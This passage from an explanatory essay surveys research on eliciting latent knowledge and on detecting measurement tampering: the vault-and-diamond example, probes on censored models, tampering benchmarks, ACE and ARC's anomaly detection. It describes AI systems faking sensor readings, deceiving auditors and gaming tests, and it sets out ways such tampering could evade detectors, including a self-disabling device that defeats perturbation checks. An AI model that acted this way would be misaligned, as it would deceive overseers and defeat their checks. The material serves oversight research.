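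Some of these methods may work by disrupting censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Prefilling the user's side of the conversation, which had been very effective on the planted secrets, made the Qwen3 models' answers worse. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that exposes one kind of concealment will expose another.

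Casademunt and colleagues also looked for ways to detect false answers. The simplest was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This was nearly as accurate as using an uncensored model for the same task. Linear probes were nearly as good on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. Sparse autoencoders revealed little beyond what was clear from the text.

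The probes were trained on pairs in which the same true sentence followed either an instruction to be accurate or an instruction to be inaccurate. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as more evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. The probes could also have detected a state that accompanies deliberate deception. Detecting that state would be useful against censorship, but a predictor that forecasts faked footage isn't trying to deceive anyone. A probe for false statements would miss deception that involves no false statements, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people this way.

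### Facts that people already have words for

In all these experiments, people knew the hidden fact and could put it into words, so a method only had to recover the fact when the model gave a false answer. The results don't show how these methods would perform with an ontology mismatch.

These methods would be harder to apply to the vault. Researchers can give a language model the sentence "The diamond is in the room" and record its activations at the last word. The vault's predictor takes footage and actions as input, so evaluators would have to record its activations for whole scenarios and label each one by whether they think the diamond is there. They also couldn't build an activation oracle in the usual way, because a copy of a video predictor can't answer questions in language. And if the predictor represents a diamond only as some complicated arrangement of smaller things, as in the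 Game of Life, there may be no single direction for a linear probe to find.

A probe that fits the evaluators' labels well could still be the wrong one. Suppose that just two of the predictor's activations matter. The first is 1 if the diamond is present and −1 if it isn't. The second is 2 if people would believe that it's present and −2 if they wouldn't. In the training scenarios people are always right, so the activations are either (1, 2) or (−1, −2). A linear classifier with the usual penalty on large weights will then weight the two activations in the ratio 1 to 2. Under the camera exploit the activations are (−1, 2), and the score is

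1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3.

The score is positive, so the probe classifies the diamond as present. If the sizes were swapped, the exploit would give (−2, 1) and a score of −3, and the probe would be right. The labels are perfect in both cases. The result depends on whether the predictor represents the truth or people's beliefs more prominently, which evaluators can't find out from scenarios where the two agree.

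More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Mallen and colleagues' experiments avoid this difficulty because Alice's correct answers differ from Bob's on many of the easy questions, so a probe that followed Bob's rule would fit the labels poorly. The vault's evaluators have no such labels. A test closer to their situation would be to train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then check whose answers it matches when they disagree.

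## Checking whether a good-looking measurement has its normal cause

When the footage shows a diamond, the vault's owner could ask only whether it does so for the usual reason, that a diamond is sitting in front of a working camera. This is an easier question than what happened to the diamond. A system that answered it reliably could reject plans that fake the picture, without anyone having to translate the predictor's world model into human concepts.

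### More sensors and more experiments

The most direct way to check a camera is to compare its footage with other evidence. Davidad, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell proposed several ways to do this, and ARC answered with counterexamples soon after its 2021 report. The proposals depend on another sensor or an experiment exposing the tampering, and on covert tampering resembling tampering that people can see.

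Suppose the owner installs extra cameras and microphones and keeps their readings out of the predictor's training. People check these readings before labelling a scenario, so they catch some tampering that the first camera missed. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts all the readings and what people would conclude from them. It has to account for the extra sensors, but it may be able to infer that they exist with little computation, from the footage or the owner's past behaviour. One reader objected that the owner controls the training data, and that a system that learned to plan only from older recordings would have little reason to allow for sensors installed later. That seems right for a sensor nobody could have expected, but a capable system might guess that worried owners add cameras.

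The owner could also train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it, and then ask about thousands of sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in training matched a real sensor, so a model that can infer that a sensor doesn't exist may treat its description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. The same reader suggested training on missing sensors too. For example, a camera could film the room before anyone installs a microphone, and the model could learn to predict from that film what the microphone later records. But if the vault's AI system searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor may be a false reading.

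Experiments after the event have similar limits. The owner could ask a second AI system for a procedure that would reveal a theft, such as building an X-ray machine. But the tampering may extend to the experiment's instruments. The second system could also propose an experiment that fakes evidence of a theft, which would make every room look suspicious.

To prevent this, the owner might count only short experiments, expecting that revealing tampering takes fewer steps than creating it. Suppose faking evidence of a theft in an untouched room takes 200 steps. If a careless thief's tampering takes 10 steps to undo, a short experiment exposes it. But if a thorough thief's tampering takes 300 steps to undo, the room he robbed looks safer than the untouched one.

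If covert tampering starts the same way as visible tampering, the owner could change a few actions in a plan and see whether something obviously wrong happens. In ARC's counterexample, the AI system begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan then stops the system before it tampers with anything.

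ARC claimed only that these failures are possible. Real attempts to fool several sensors at once will often go wrong, and failed attempts may show what successful ones look like.

### A benchmark for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on four datasets. Each case has several measurements of the same outcome. People understand the trusted cases well enough to know that the measurements are right. In the untrusted cases, every measurement may look good even though the outcome was bad, and the training data doesn't show which cases these are. A detection method has to score real successes above fake ones, and AUROC measures how reliably it does this.

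In the simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item on it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then prints the greatest shine and hardness of any item and a description of the vault's contents. In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40% were real successes, 10% were fake ones, and 15% produced conflicting measurements.

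The second dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit. In some of them, it plans to deceive an auditor instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records. The third dataset pairs functions with tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers can pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 by doubling the first number. The fourth dataset is about edited texts, and its designers call it convoluted.

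Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning them into tampering detectors. The most successful, called probing for evidence of tampering, works as follows:

1. Researchers collect the untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, since this suggests a failed attempt at tampering.
2. They train a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish these cases from trusted ones.
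3. They apply the probe to untrusted cases in which every measurement looks good. The more a case resembles the failed attempts, the more likely it is to be fake.

The table compares it with two other methods on the diamond programs.

| Method | How it learns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Compares cases with conflicting measurements to trusted cases | 0.93–0.95 |
| Dirtiness probing | Compares untrusted successes to trusted ones, on the guess that fakes look stranger | 0.91 |
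| Exclusion fine-tuning | Predicts whether all measurements look good, but skips untrusted cases where they do | 0.89 |

An owner also needs a cutoff between real and fake, but nobody has labels for choosing it. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of cases that looked good and set a cutoff meant to let through 5% of the fakes. The two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

The other two datasets were harder. On the edited texts, probing for evidence helped but did much worse than a probe trained with the right answers. On the functions, no method beat the simple baselines. Failed attempts don't leave strong evidence behind in either dataset. For example, code with an innocent mistake can also pass one test and fail another.

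Roger and colleagues found a more worrying failure. The evidence probe stopped working when they changed the stories to state whether the auditor's findings would conflict or contain signs of tampering. They think a probe in this situation may learn whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether anyone has tampered. That would be another human simulator, and a capable predictor could infer what the auditor would find even if the story didn't state it. Training an entire model, instead of a probe, to predict evidence of tampering gave an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95 in some versions.

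Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the original evidence probe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Its AUROC was 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the 2023 study. They suspect that small differences in the trained predictors explain the improvement and warn against comparing the figures directly.

Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted cases but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns whether the diamond appears to be there and the other learns whether it is actually there. Tampering only hides bad outcomes, so the classifier that answers "no" when they disagree should be tracking the actual diamond. ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamond programs and beat the simple baselines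 by a wide margin on the stories.

This could help against a system too skilled to leave failed attempts behind. But the user has to guess the minimum share of cases on which the classifiers should disagree, and the classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant.

In their announcement, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Roger and colleagues call detecting tampering their best guess at the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A reader replied in a comment that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Such measurements are easier to build for some tasks than for others. At a power station, several meters could show within a week whether an AI system was generating electricity or just buying it from someone else. There is no equivalent for research whose value becomes clear only when the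 whole problem is solved. The benchmark also uses fixed examples, so it doesn't show what would happen if a system learned to evade the detector.

### The normal reason for a diamond on the screen

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published in November 2022, describes a more general approach. It looks for an explanation of the predictor's forecasts in cases without tampering, then checks whether the same explanation covers a new case:

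1. Developers collect situations in which the diamond stays on camera and they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything.
2. They search for an explanation of why the predictor, given its weights, forecasts a diamond in these situations.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond under a new plan, they test whether that explanation accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, they reject the plan.

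People don't need to understand the explanation as long as an algorithm can find and apply it, so the method avoids translation. It also differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. The predictor can reach its forecast in an unusual way even when the plan looks ordinary, and can reason as usual about a plan that looks strange.

Suppose the predictor models the vault as atoms and light. It forecasts a steady image because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. Between two frames of video, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake that reflects light the same way. The image stays steady, but now because the robber studied and copied the diamond. If the robber attacks the camera instead, the image no longer comes from light reflecting off the diamond. Even a copy that matched the diamond atom for atom would be an anomaly, because the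 atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

Christiano suggests a simpler test in the Game of Life. Two sensors lie on a diagonal, 50 cells apart horizontally and 50 vertically, and each reports whether one cell is live. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings follow the same pattern as in training, but a good detector should notice that two gliders caused them instead of one.

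### Explanations that fall short of proof

Nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights lead it to model diamonds as persisting from one moment to the next. ARC therefore looks for heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that further arguments can revise. A common starting point is to presume that two quantities are independent until somebody finds a connection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera shows the diamond in 90% of the trusted forecasts, and a pressure plate registers its weight in 90%. If the two readings were independent, both would look good in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of forecasts. In fact both look good in 90%, so the argument has to account for the other nine points. Let D be a variable in the predictor that is 1 if the diamond stays and 0 if it doesn't, and let both sensors simply report D. Then

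Cov(camera, plate) = Var(D) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

which is exactly the missing amount. The argument has explained why the sensors agree by finding a variable that both depend on, and nobody had to label that variable "diamond".

A real predictor would have many reasons to expect a good picture, and a few trusted cases might contain tampering that people missed. The Alignment Research Center therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of good pictures that could have bad causes. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the good pictures might contain all the innocent reasons and no others. If any such set fails to explain a new case, the owner treats the case as suspicious.

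For example, suppose nobody attempts a theft in 70% of the good pictures, a locked door stops the thief in 29.1%, a guard dog does so in 0.4%, and tampering accounts for 0.5%. With ε at 1%, a set that explains enough must include the first two explanations but can leave out the dog and the tampering. The rule therefore catches the tampering but also raises a false alarm about the dog. A small enough ε would prevent the false alarm, but the developers could then rely on the rule to catch tampering only if they were sure that tampering was rarer still.

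### Harmless novelties

A greater problem is that the AI system may protect the diamond in a way that never occurred in the trusted cases. Suppose nobody attempted a theft in those cases, so the normal reason for a good picture is that nobody tried to steal anything. If the AI system then uses a trap to stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the trap just as it would flag a hacked camera.

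The owner could tolerate some false alarms. If the owner considers 1,000 plans, 10 of which fake the picture, an alarm that catches all 10 and flags 5% of the honest plans goes off about 60 times. The owner could discard all 60 and still have 940 plans. But the 50 or so honest plans discarded would tend to be the inventive ones, and the owner has a powerful AI system because ordinary defences won't stop a skilled robber. If thieves keep improving, the detector might eventually reject every plan that works. A commenter under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* argued that in the typical important case, people want something done for unusual reasons.

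Christiano's proposed remedy uses two sensors to locate the diamond in the predictor's reasoning. An empty room and a successful trap both affect the camera and the pressure plate by keeping the diamond in place. Tampering affects the two sensors without going through the diamond. The detector looks for a partial explanation that meets three conditions:

- It explains nearly all the agreement between the sensors in the trusted cases.
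- It explains each sensor's reading separately in the new case.
- It explains as little as possible of their agreement in the new case.

With the trap, the partial explanation must include the link from the trap to the diamond, because otherwise it couldn't explain either reading. It must also include the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because it needs that link to explain the trusted cases. Together these links explain the agreement in the new case, so the alarm doesn't go off. With tampering, the partial explanation can include the changes to the camera and to the plate but leave out the fact that a single robber made both. The agreement then looks like a coincidence, and the alarm goes off.

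Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but put most of it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations would work.

A former ARC researcher later described a related idea, which relies on tampering being fragile. With half its actions missing, an honest plan may let a thief take the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it's gone, whereas a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if various actions were left out, and flag any plan that could produce conflicting readings.

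The researcher saw several problems. The number of possible omissions doubles with each additional action. A plan to hire someone to tamper with the cameras might succeed or fail as a whole, and so never produce a conflict. An honest plan could be mistaken for tampering if the thief was also attacking the cameras, because leaving out half of the defence would let the thief reach half of the cameras. Roger and colleagues raise the same concern about outside attackers for detectors that rely on evidence of failed tampering.

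### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

Researchers can test simpler anomaly detectors without waiting for a theory of explanation. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes the task of distinguishing Alice's way of answering from Bob's in quirky models as an instance of Christiano's problem. An earlier detector had reached an AUROC of 0.95 on this task, but it could have relied on Bob's name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made relying on names harder. They used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow Bob's faulty rules, and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data.

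Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations, or the estimated effects of changing them, were from their values on easy, trusted questions. The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors on three tasks, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Population of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
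| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Adding more names lowered scores on most tasks, which supports the suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name "Bob". The detectors were often nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues removed combinations in which a model hadn't learned the faulty rules during training, but some of the remaining Llama models barely followed those rules on the test questions. Their failure to follow the rules explains some low scores, but not those on population and sentiment, where Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character. The population questions were also flawed because the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

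None of these detectors uses a heuristic explanation of the model, so their failures don't refute ARC's idea. But different methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and combining two kinds of signal didn't improve the results. So even if an owner used several detectors, they might all miss the same attack.

### ARC's programme since 2022

In 2022 ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining heuristic arguments and another third to using them for anomaly detection. Finding the explanations looked like the hardest part, and Christiano thought there was a good chance it would be impossible. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives one argument for optimism. Training produces models that compress facts such as "apples fall" and "pears fall" into a general rule, even though someone could have doubted that gradient descent would learn to do this. A similar search might find good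 explanations of those models.

The former ARC researcher was more pessimistic, and worried more about the lack of even a rough idea of the algorithms than about any particular obstacle. ARC had often worked on an easier problem, in which developers have a slow, trusted system and want to know quickly when a faster one would give a different answer. The easier problem at least defines an anomaly, but the researcher doubted that this would help developers find one. In chess, for example, a search of every continuation and a strong neural network often choose the same move, but their computations may have no parts in common.

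By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved further from anomaly detection, which its overview from that year calls optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a precise mathematical conjecture, and according to the overview, it isn't clear how a detector would work. ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does when the weights are random. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these estimates.

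This is progress on a well-defined problem, but it is still far from solving the vault example. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a trained network would cause a catastrophe, then train the network to reduce that estimate. To do so, it would have to describe the structure that training adds to the weights, handle realistic inputs and define what counts as a good outcome. The overview describes the last of these as the most neglected part of the programme.

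This plan still includes elicitation, but in a different form. ARC wants its estimator to incorporate every fact the network learns during training. If a harmful plan depended on chemistry that no person knew, the estimate would take that chemistry into account, even though nobody had asked the network about it. The overview also mentions that anomaly detection, if it worked, could distinguish a good world from one where the cameras had been hacked. But ARC's immediate target is no longer getting a model to answer questions truthfully. Christiano has since returned as executive director, and *Returning to ARC* gives the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment.

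### When an alarm is enough

A reliable alarm would be enough for an owner who has enough plans to discard the suspicious ones, or for a developer who can switch a system off and investigate. In both cases, the measurements have to be trustworthy when nobody tampers with them, and the alarm has to go off before the harm is done. The predictor can help with the timing, because the owner can check its forecast of the measurements before carrying out a plan.

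An alarm is much less useful when every available plan sets it off. The unusual cause could be a better trap or a better way to fool the camera, and the owner would have to know which one the AI system had invented. After a theft, the owner can learn from an alarm that the picture on the screen has an abnormal cause, but to get the diamond back they also need to know who took it and where it is now.
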